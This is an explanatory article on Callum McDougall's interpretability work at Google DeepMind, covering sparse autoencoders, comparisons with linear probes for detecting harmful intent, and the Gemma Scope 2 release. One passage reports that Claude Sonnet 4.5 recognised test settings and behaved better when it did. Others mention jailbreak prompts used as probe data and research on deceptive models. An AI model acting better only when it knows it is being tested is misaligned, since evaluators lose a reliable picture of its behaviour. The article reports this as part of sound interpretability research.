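# Callum McDougall's Research on Google DeepMind's Mechanistic Interpretability Team

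## McDougall's role on the team and how sparse autoencoders work

Callum McDougall is a researcher on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads. The team studies the numbers inside neural networks to work out how the networks produce their outputs. McDougall also founded ARENA, a four-to-five-week course that teaches engineering skills for AI safety research, and spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team. Much of his published work at DeepMind concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to break a language model's internal state into parts a person might be able to name.

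### From ARENA to DeepMind

McDougall's first paper with Nanda, *Copy Suppression* (2023), predates his time at either company. It explains a single component of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. McDougall shares first authorship with Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing. McDougall listed his affiliation as independent, Nanda supervised from Google DeepMind, and funding came through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors.

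The component was an attention head, one of the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. Given the text "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers lean towards repeating "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the model's score for that word, which leaves more probability for "war". To measure how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains, McDougall and his co-authors deleted everything else the head does and compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from deleting the head's whole direct effect. On ordinary web text, the mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the effect. They knew of no fuller account of any single component in a language model, though they could not say when the head suppresses strongly and when weakly.

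It is less clear when McDougall joined DeepMind. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he mentions his six months at Anthropic and his current job at DeepMind but dates neither. He had written this by April 2025, so he had joined by then. He taught throughout ARENA's early 2024 course, while the autumn 2024 course had a new team and rotating teaching assistants. If he went to Anthropic only after the early 2024 course, he joined DeepMind in autumn 2024 at the earliest. He has continued to work on the course, and ARENA credits him with a new chapter on alignment science for its May and June 2026 session.

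*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a well-known paper from this period, came from Anthropic, not DeepMind. It traces the intermediate steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. Callum McDougall is listed among its Anthropic authors, but not as a lead or core contributor. That fits his own remark that he worked on some of the Anthropic team's papers.

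### The team and his share of its work

In *About Me*, Nanda describes the team's job as trying to reverse-engineer the algorithms and structures that a trained network has learned. In 2025 the team turned towards more practical aims. It publishes papers and also posts informal updates on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked discussion sites where many AI safety researchers share their work. McDougall was not among the seven people who wrote the first update, in 2024. In it, the Google DeepMind team said it was collecting small investigations, replications and negative results that didn't meet its bar for a paper. It expected to be wrong about some of them and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's ideas at a lab meeting. Its two main goals at the time were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on how SAEs behave.

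Nearly everything McDougall has published at DeepMind has several authors, but the team is fairly careful about credit. The second progress update, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, lists separate names for each part. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes a statement of who did what, and *How transparent is DiffusionGemma (and why it matters)* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues) marks the primary contributors. For the remaining posts, the best guide is the order of names in *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the team's series on LessWrong.

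| Date | Work | McDougall's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Progress Update #2, on SAEs and practical tasks (Smith and colleagues) | Wrote one part alone, co-wrote two others, signed the whole |
| December 2025 | "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" | Signed, sixth of eight authors |
| December 2025 | "How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?" | Signed, sixth of eight authors |
| December 2025 (paper dated September) | *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall and colleagues) | Led the writing and the bulk of the project |
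| June 2026 | *How transparent is DiffusionGemma* (Engels and colleagues) | One of three primary contributors |
| June 2026 | "Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits" | First of three authors |

McDougall alone wrote the section of the 2025 update on scoring how interpretable an SAE is. He co-wrote two others, one on training SAEs on chat data and one on removing units that are active too often. He also co-authored two projects with outside researchers, but was not a lead author on either. One is SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. The other is a write-up in which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, replicated and extended the kind of tracing that Anthropic had done on Claude.

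### What a sparse autoencoder computes

When a language model reads text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token at every layer. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, and so are the model's individual neurons, most of which do several seemingly unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues explain that this may be partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept cannot have its own neuron. Researchers call this superposition. If that is right, it makes sense to look for directions, which are patterns across all the numbers in an activation. The hope behind SAEs is that each activation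 is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large stock, and that each direction in the stock means something.

An SAE tries to learn the stock from activations alone, without labels. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and turns it into a much longer vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f(x)$:

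$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

$W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the $M$ columns of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is the amount of that direction to add. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents". Many other researchers call them "features", but that word also refers to the concepts the model supposedly uses, and nobody knows whether an SAE's directions match those concepts.

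An SAE has a large dictionary of latents, but only a small number are active on each token. SAEs in the Gemma Scope 2 release have between about 16,000 and one million latents, with training targets of 10 to 150 active latents per token. This count is called the L0, and researchers usually average it over many tokens.

### The threshold and the loss

The team's usual choice for $\sigma$ is JumpReLU, which McDougall's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed. It has a positive threshold $\theta$ for every latent, and training sets each threshold separately:

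$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $z$ is the encoder's raw score for the latent, before $\sigma$ is applied. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it stay unchanged.

A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the SAE has four latents. Set both offsets to zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, so that a latent's raw score is the dot product of its direction with the activation (multiply matching entries, then add). For the activation $x = (1.3, 1.5)$ the encoder produces:

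| Latent | Direction | Raw score | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.14 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only latent 3 is active, so the L0 is 1. The decoder multiplies latent 3's direction by 1.98 and gets (1.188, 1.584), which is close to the original.

Early SAEs used the plain ReLU function, which zeroes negative scores and keeps all the others. In this example, it would activate latents 1, 2 and 3 together, and their sum, roughly (2.49, 3.08), would be about twice as long as it should be. Negative offsets in the encoder, say −1.6 for the first two latents and −0.5 for the third, would turn off latents 1 and 2, but they would also reduce latent 3 from 1.98 to 1.48, making the rebuilt vector too short. JumpReLU avoids this problem because its threshold determines whether a latent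 is active without changing its size. A rival design, TopK, similarly separates whether a latent is active from how large it is by keeping only the K highest scores for each token.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and thresholds to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L0 multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks to set how much each active latent adds to the loss. Early SAEs instead used an L1 penalty, which is based on the summed size of the outputs and so pushes every active latent towards a smaller value. Under an L0 penalty, an active latent adds the same amount to the loss whether its output is 0.6 or 60.

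In the toy case the squared error is 0.0196. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.0196 + 0.1 = 0.1196. Now suppose the thresholds had come out differently, so that latents 1 and 2 were active and latent 3 was not. They would rebuild $x$ perfectly, as 1.3 times the first direction plus 1.5 times the second, but at the price of two latents, for a loss of 0.2. One latent wins. Drop $\lambda$ to 0.01 and the order flips: the single latent costs 0.0296 and the exact pair only 0.02. (A real SAE can't choose afresh for every token, because it has to live with one set of weights and thresholds for all of them.)

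The L0 changes in whole steps, so a tiny shift in a threshold usually leaves it unchanged, and ordinary gradient descent provides no signal about which way to move the threshold during training. The team therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing slope with an approximate one based on the scores very near the threshold.

### Linear probes

There is a much older and simpler way of getting information out of activations. To build a linear probe, a researcher collects examples that have some property and examples that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear classifier to the activations. For each new activation the probe computes

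$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and gives the answer "yes" when $s$ is above some cut-off. The vector $w$ is a single direction, and the researcher fits it to the labels.

An SAE and a probe therefore both use directions, but they find them differently. In the toy case, the SAE has four directions, all fixed before anyone chooses what to detect. A probe can learn any direction in the plane, including one that matches no latent. It also takes far less compute to train than a full set of SAEs, but it can't find something nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues say one reason people expect unsupervised methods such as SAEs to help with safety is that they make it easier to find things in a model that no one was looking for.

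### No list of true features

Researchers can check a probe by comparing its answers with labels on examples it was not trained on. They have no comparable check for an SAE, as the toy case shows. Suppose someone reads the texts on which each latent is active and labels latent 1 "French", latent 2 "questions" and latent 3 "cooking". The activation (1.3, 1.5) then comes out as cooking with the higher $\lambda$ and as a question in French with the lower one. Both descriptions rebuild the activation well, and the loss contains no term for which of them matches what the model is doing. Deciding between them would require a list of the concepts the model really uses, and no such list exists for any language model.

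The team tried early on to get around this by using models simple enough that the answer was known. In the 2024 update, Google DeepMind researchers described training SAEs on compressed versions of Tracr models, which are transformers that a compiler builds to run a prewritten program. They ran into a range of difficulties and came to suspect that they could hardly compress such a model without changing its algorithm. They also tried a standard toy model of superposition but found it too simple for them to learn much about language models from it.

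By the second update, Smith and colleagues had deeper doubts. They thought SAEs were clearly picking up something, with far more structure than chance would produce. But when an arbitrary sentence is entered into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, they noted that the latents that activate often have no clear explanation, and they were unsure whether a set of "true concepts" exists inside a model at all. When McDougall and colleagues evaluated their own SAEs, they still wrote that the field had no agreed measure of SAE quality.

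Labels for a practical task are much easier to get than a list of true features. In 2025 the team scored SAEs and linear probes against the same labels on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

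## The 2025 test of sparse autoencoders against simple probes

By early 2025 the team had put a great deal of work into SAEs but still could not say how useful they were. Smith and colleagues hoped that SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as working out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. They thought a decent approximation of the model's full list of concepts might be enough for this. But they reasoned that if SAEs were on course to be that useful, SAEs should already let people do something that is hard to do without them. They chose detecting harmful intent as a downstream task, meaning one that can be described and scored without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs on it with a simpler method that served as a strong baseline.

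Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy wrote the part on probing. McDougall contributed to the comparison by retraining SAEs with Smith and Conmy to check that the test was fair.

### Why a few latents might beat a dense probe

An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning that it can put weight on every number in an activation. This flexibility also lets it learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold by chance in the training data and stop working on data from elsewhere. For example, if all the harmful training examples happened to end in a full stop, a probe could do well by detecting full stops.

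Smith and his co-authors assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have given each of these its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then pick the relevant concepts and have little room for accidents. This is a k-sparse probe, and it computes

$$s = \sum_{i \in I} w_i f_i(x) + b$$

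where $I$ is a set of $k$ latents, $f_i(x)$ is the output of latent $i$, and the weights $w_i$ and offset $b$ come from fitting the probe to labels. The researchers picked the set in two ways. One was to take the latents whose average output differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. The other was to fit a probe with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, then refit it on the latents that remained. The two gave similar results.

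SAEs, which learn without labels, were expected to beat simple probes only out of distribution (OOD), on prompts that came from different sources than the training prompts or were made in different ways.

### The experiment

The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of one of Google's open models. The probes read its activations at layer 20, where they worked most reliably. Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets, including a set of prompts that sound toxic but are harmless.

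Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers also put harmful-sounding text inside harmless requests, such as asking only how many words it contained. The OOD set used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests from the training set. The researchers labeled prompts by what the user wanted, so a harmful request counted as "harmful" whether or not the model refused it.

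They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.0.

| Probe | On familiar data | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, on the residual stream | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training set | Below the dense probe, though sometimes close after retraining on chat data |
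| 2 to 50 SAE latents | Nearly perfect with enough latents | Clearly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense, on the SAE's rebuilt activation | 0.0018 lower than on the original activation | 0.048 lower than on the original activation |

With between 5 and 20 latents, the k-sparse probes nearly matched the dense probe on familiar data. Contrary to the team's prediction, they lost more performance than the dense probe when the data changed. The dense probe's score of 0.999 also surprised the researchers, because detecting harmful intent had seemed like a complicated task. An SAE probe could realistically do no better than match that score.

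The last row of the table helps locate the problem. A probe on the reconstructed activation has little practical value, but it can use every direction, so its drop in performance can't come from having too few latents. The SAE must have discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs had one success, which was to expose a flaw in the data. Among the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the researchers found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts from Alpaca included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences, and doubted that they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone. The dense probe that SAEs were compared against also benefited, because it was then trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean.

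### McDougall's SAEs for chat

An obvious objection to the first round of results concerned the SAEs' training data. The SAEs came from the team's original Gemma Scope release. Those for the chat model were trained on its activations on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages, which included none of the model's replies in conversations. If a model represents harmful intent mainly in chat, these SAEs had little chance to learn it.

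McDougall, Smith and Conmy tried two remedies. They trained new SAEs on chat data alone, and they finetuned existing SAEs by training them a little further on chat data. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, so they recommended finetuning, which is easier. Probes on single latents improved the most. Overall, retraining closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The OOD loss on the rebuilt activations fell only from 0.048 to 0.039.

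Smith and colleagues also tested whether the SAEs had trouble adapting to chat because all their latents were already in use. Before finetuning some of the SAEs, they reset a share of the latents to random values. In other runs, they added the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data. Neither change made a clear difference to the probes' performance. They suspected that their setup might be too noisy to reveal small differences, so these null results are weak evidence. Still, the missing chat data explained some of the SAEs' deficit, but probably not all of it.

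### Other evidence and the decision

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to make them change course. They also had results from several parallel projects. In the broadest, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and tested probes with little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data.

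For the first two conditions, they tested whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of five ordinary methods would help a practitioner. On each dataset they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes available and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. On average, the SAE probes added nothing. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the data has shifted, so for those conditions they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard dense probe. The SAE probe again had no advantage.

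One of their cases shows how an SAE probe can fail on new data even when it uses the right latent. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64. The latent was active on the English phrase but not on the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain an earlier result in favour of SAEs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to combine tokens. SAEs also seemed at first to offer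 a unique advantage with spurious correlations, but simpler methods then found the same problems.

This paper strongly supports the team's result, though it is not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote it. Smith and colleagues also cited other researchers' negative results on using SAEs to remove knowledge from models, steer their behaviour and detect deception.

The team deprioritised research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least for a while, to explore other topics, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. It thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and that they were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon. It still planned to use them, especially to investigate strange behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. It did not claim that SAEs were useless, that nobody should work on them or that probes would outperform them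 on every out-of-distribution task.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

In an exchange about the update, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, questioned what the experiment had tested. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people can understand, with nothing missing, Marks would not expect a sparse probe on its latents to generalise much better than a dense one. In Marks's view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That might be false however good the SAE is, in which case the result would count against interpretability in general as a way to build classifiers.

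The team had already moved partway towards this position. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform simple probes. Perhaps harmful intent, as the datasets label it, is not a simple function of a few concepts. Or perhaps it is, but their SAEs had learned those concepts badly or missed some. A good SAE might also have latents for the spurious cues, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe use the latents for real cues instead. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

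Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for the decision. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown many flaws, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. Nanda also said that the team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. Nanda would have been content with SAE probes that did slightly worse than dense ones, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. If harmful intent is not one of a model's own concepts, a tool that finds only those concepts is less useful for detecting it, which is a task people care about.

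Marks is right about the k-sparse probes, whose poor results could come from either a bad SAE or a bad idea about classifiers. But his objection doesn't apply to the dense probe on rebuilt activations. An SAE that missed nothing would rebuild each activation exactly, so the probe would lose nothing. With the team's SAEs it lost 0.048, because of a defect in the SAEs themselves.

Marks proposed a fairer test in which people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of their shifted datasets, with a language model ranking eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On two of those datasets, restricting the probe to the top-ranked latent raised its score by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the data changed.

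Rajamanoharan's reply was closer to Marks's own view. Rajamanoharan now regarded SAEs as one unsupervised technique among others, like clustering algorithms. They can give a quick first picture of what is going on in a model, but they often divide things up awkwardly. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably do better. Marks agreed with most of this and granted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation had to revise their views substantially.

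They still disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to cases where no one can collect data that isolates the thinking they want to check. The harmful-intent task had plenty of labels, so its results provide little evidence about those cases.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team turned these lessons into a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and a companion post on which problems to work on. McDougall signed both. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called them posts "that I put out" about the team's current thinking.

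The team said it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress on that problem. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develops new ones only when those fail. By this standard, the team thought it had made serious tactical errors with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how useful a given improvement was.

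Its main example came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%, but partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although many researchers had hoped they would find clean directions for concepts.

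Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this way of choosing projects could steer people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Bau made a related case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), using the example of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at Jupiter. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 update, answered Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The team accepted that some of the field should follow its curiosity but said its members disagreed about how much, so McDougall's own view can't be inferred from his signature.

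Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, made a more specific challenge a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that people who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will keep working on very different future systems. He also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their written explanations and measure how much worse the model gets. Every current method scores zero on the strictest such measures, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

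One commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because an AI system learns more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind, and that anything less starts to look like the pragmatic approach. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. In practice, the two camps seem to disagree mostly about how many people should do each kind of work, which a test like the one on harmful intent can't settle.

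### Comparisons in 2026

Results since then have mostly gone the same way, with some complications. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and finds that verdicts on SAEs depend heavily on the task and the strength of the baseline. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, a direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, however, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the SAE.

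Marks's question about a perfect SAE is easier to study on synthetic data, where researchers know the true concepts because they put them there. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes on SAE latents matched or did worse than ordinary linear probes out of distribution. The same kind of probe did best on codes that an algorithm computed separately for each example from the true dictionary. So a near-ideal decomposition can beat an ordinary linear probe, at least when the property to detect is one of the true concepts, and nobody knows whether harmful intent is such a concept in Gemma.

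Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also began with synthetic data, made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems true of real models, three of four SAE designs, including the DeepMind team's JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for roughly 71% of the variance.

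They then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping either the encoder or the decoder at or near its random starting values. On a test of probes that use few latents, these restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and fully trained ones 0.72. On automated interpretability scores, which use a language model to judge how well people could understand the latents, the restricted SAEs got 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. Common tests can therefore barely distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. The results do not show that trained SAEs find nothing, because the other half of each restricted SAE could still learn. McDougall had pointed out a different weakness in automated interpretability scores in his part of the 2025 update.

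## Scoring and training sparse autoencoders, and the Gemma Scope 2 release

Some latents in a trained SAE fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers call these latents dense, and often can't say what one stands for because the texts it fires on seem to have little in common. Two of McDougall's contributions to the 2025 update concern dense latents, which the team later removed from Gemma Scope 2, the release he led.

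### Weighting the score by firing frequency

In the version of automated interpretability scoring that McDougall described, a language model reads texts on which a latent is most active, texts from each lower band of activity, and random texts on which it does not activate. The model writes an explanation of what activates the latent, then estimates the latent's peak activation in each of several new, unlabeled texts. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. It is 1 if the estimates rank the texts correctly and about 0 if they are guesses.

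Researchers usually averaged this score over all latents, counting each latent once. McDougall pointed out that anyone who runs ordinary text through a model will see the common latents far more often than the rare ones. He therefore recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $\omega_i$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

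Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents of two kinds:

| Latents | Score of each | Fires on | Number active on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 rare | 0.9 | 0.1% of tokens | 0.99 |
| 10 dense | 0.1 | 50% of tokens | 5 |

The unweighted average is 0.89, which looks excellent. The weighted average is (0.99 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 5.99, or 0.23. The weighted average is closer to a user's experience, since about five of the six latents active on a typical token are ones nobody can explain.

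McDougall imagined a more extreme case, an SAE in which nearly every latent detects one particular pair of neighbouring tokens and only the small remainder reconstructs the activation. It would get a very good unweighted score but be almost useless for understanding the model.

### A penalty on common latents

The standard SAE loss adds $\lambda$ for every active latent. Averaged over a batch of tokens, this L0 penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \omega_i$, where $\omega_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. The penalty depends only on the sum of these frequencies, so for a given sum it is the same whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly and the rest almost never. It therefore does little to prevent dense latents that help reconstruct activations.

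Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The researcher chooses $\omega_0$, the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the original one. Latents much rarer than $\omega_0$ cost about the same as before, while much more common ones cost far more:

| | L0 penalty | New penalty, $\omega_0$ = 0.1 | New penalty, $\omega_0$ = 0.01 |
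|---|---|---|---|
| One latent firing on 50% of tokens | 0.5λ | 3.0λ | 25.5λ |
| Fifty latents firing on 1% each | 0.5λ | 0.55λ | 1.0λ |

They also considered the simpler option of penalising only the squared frequency. For a given average frequency, this would minimise the variance, pushing all latents towards firing equally often and removing the rare ones along with the common ones.

To test the penalty, they trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, using both values of $\omega_0$. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents, and with $\omega_0$ at 0.1 it barely changed how often the other latents fired. At a given L0, the new SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, but they compared well with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, an earlier design by Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

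The interpretability results depended on how the three researchers averaged the scores. Without weighting, there was no clear pattern, though TopK and Gated SAEs were slightly ahead. With weighting, the new SAEs tended to beat ordinary JumpReLU, while Gated SAEs did best at low L0. Most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but past a certain point the new ones became more interpretable, which the researchers could not explain.

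They were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement overall, and they had not tested it on practical tasks such as steering or probing. They also worried that a dense latent might split into several rarer ones that were just as hard to explain. The table shows why this could happen. Replacing one latent that fires on half of all tokens with fifty that fire on 1% each cuts the penalty from 3.0λ to 0.55λ, whether or not the fifty are interpretable.

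Weighted scoring partly protects against this. Fifty fragments that each score 0.1 together have the same weight in the average as the single latent they replaced, so splitting alone can't raise it. The higher weighted scores therefore suggest that the latents active on a typical token became at least somewhat easier for a language model to explain.

### Are dense latents real features?

A commenter on the update questioned whether dense latents should be broken up at all. The commenter argued that these latents might represent something the model computes on a large share of tokens, in which case breaking them up would take the SAE further from the model's own features even as its interpretability scores improved. The authors replied that this was quite plausible. They had shared the penalty as an idea for others to build on, and would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing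 with SAE work. They also defended improvised training methods, saying these often work well in machine learning as long as the evaluation measures the right thing. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) soon supported the objection in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which Rajamanoharan co-wrote. They found the directions covered by the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted those directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had many dense ones. Dense latents therefore seem to come from the model's activations rather than from an accident of training.

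Sun and colleagues also explained some of these latents. Certain latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. In the last layer, others raise or lower the model's scores for words that begin with a particular letter. Some come in opposed pairs whose meaning seems to change with the text. One pair appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Automated scoring tests a single explanation across all texts, so a latent like this would probably score low even if the model relies on it.

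Sun and colleagues wrote that their results challenge attempts to use a penalty to remove dense latents, and cited the work by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith. But they had explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspected that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. If so, a penalty on frequency alone will remove meaningful dense latents along with the noisy ones.

### SAEBench and Matryoshka training

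A single interpretability score is a weak basis for choosing between SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight evaluations. McDougall implemented its automated interpretability test with Adam Karvonen. The language model only has to pick out the texts on which a latent fires, and the score is the share it gets right, so these scores are not comparable with the correlations in the update.

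| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on rebuilt activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well an explanation predicts where a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can detect a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept fails on particular cases |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes some knowledge and leaves the rest |
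| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes a classifier's bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, but not others, such as the language spoken there |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Better reconstruction at a given L0 is the usual goal of SAE research, but it did not reliably come with better results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs but came first on five of the eight evaluations at typical levels of sparsity.

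Matryoshka SAEs suffer less from feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "mammal" and another for "pig". Both should fire on the word "pig", but the loss is lower if the "pig" latent also encodes that a pig is a mammal and the "mammal" latent fires on every mammal except pigs. Someone reading the labels could then conclude that the model does not treat pigs as mammals. Matryoshka training orders the latents and requires the first small group to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes it, and so on. The smallest group has little room for a "pig" latent, so its "mammal" latent has to cover pigs too.

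Later work cast doubt on some of the SAEBench results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had co-written SAEBench, concluded that researchers should not use spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation to judge SAEs. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE received more training. Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs were on these two tests. Chanin did not audit the absorption test.

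The automated interpretability test was highly repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But the test could not reliably distinguish four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE. Chanin also could not check it against known features, because the synthetic data used for such checks contains no text to explain.

### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

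McDougall and his colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, which they released in December 2025. It covers the pretrained and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, they stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. To their knowledge, it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

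| Tool | Layers |
|---|---|
| SAEs | Every layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Four layers have a wider choice of sizes and L0 targets |
| Transcoders | Every layer, with and without skip connections |
| Crosscoders | The same four layers together, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers together, for the 270M and 1B models only |

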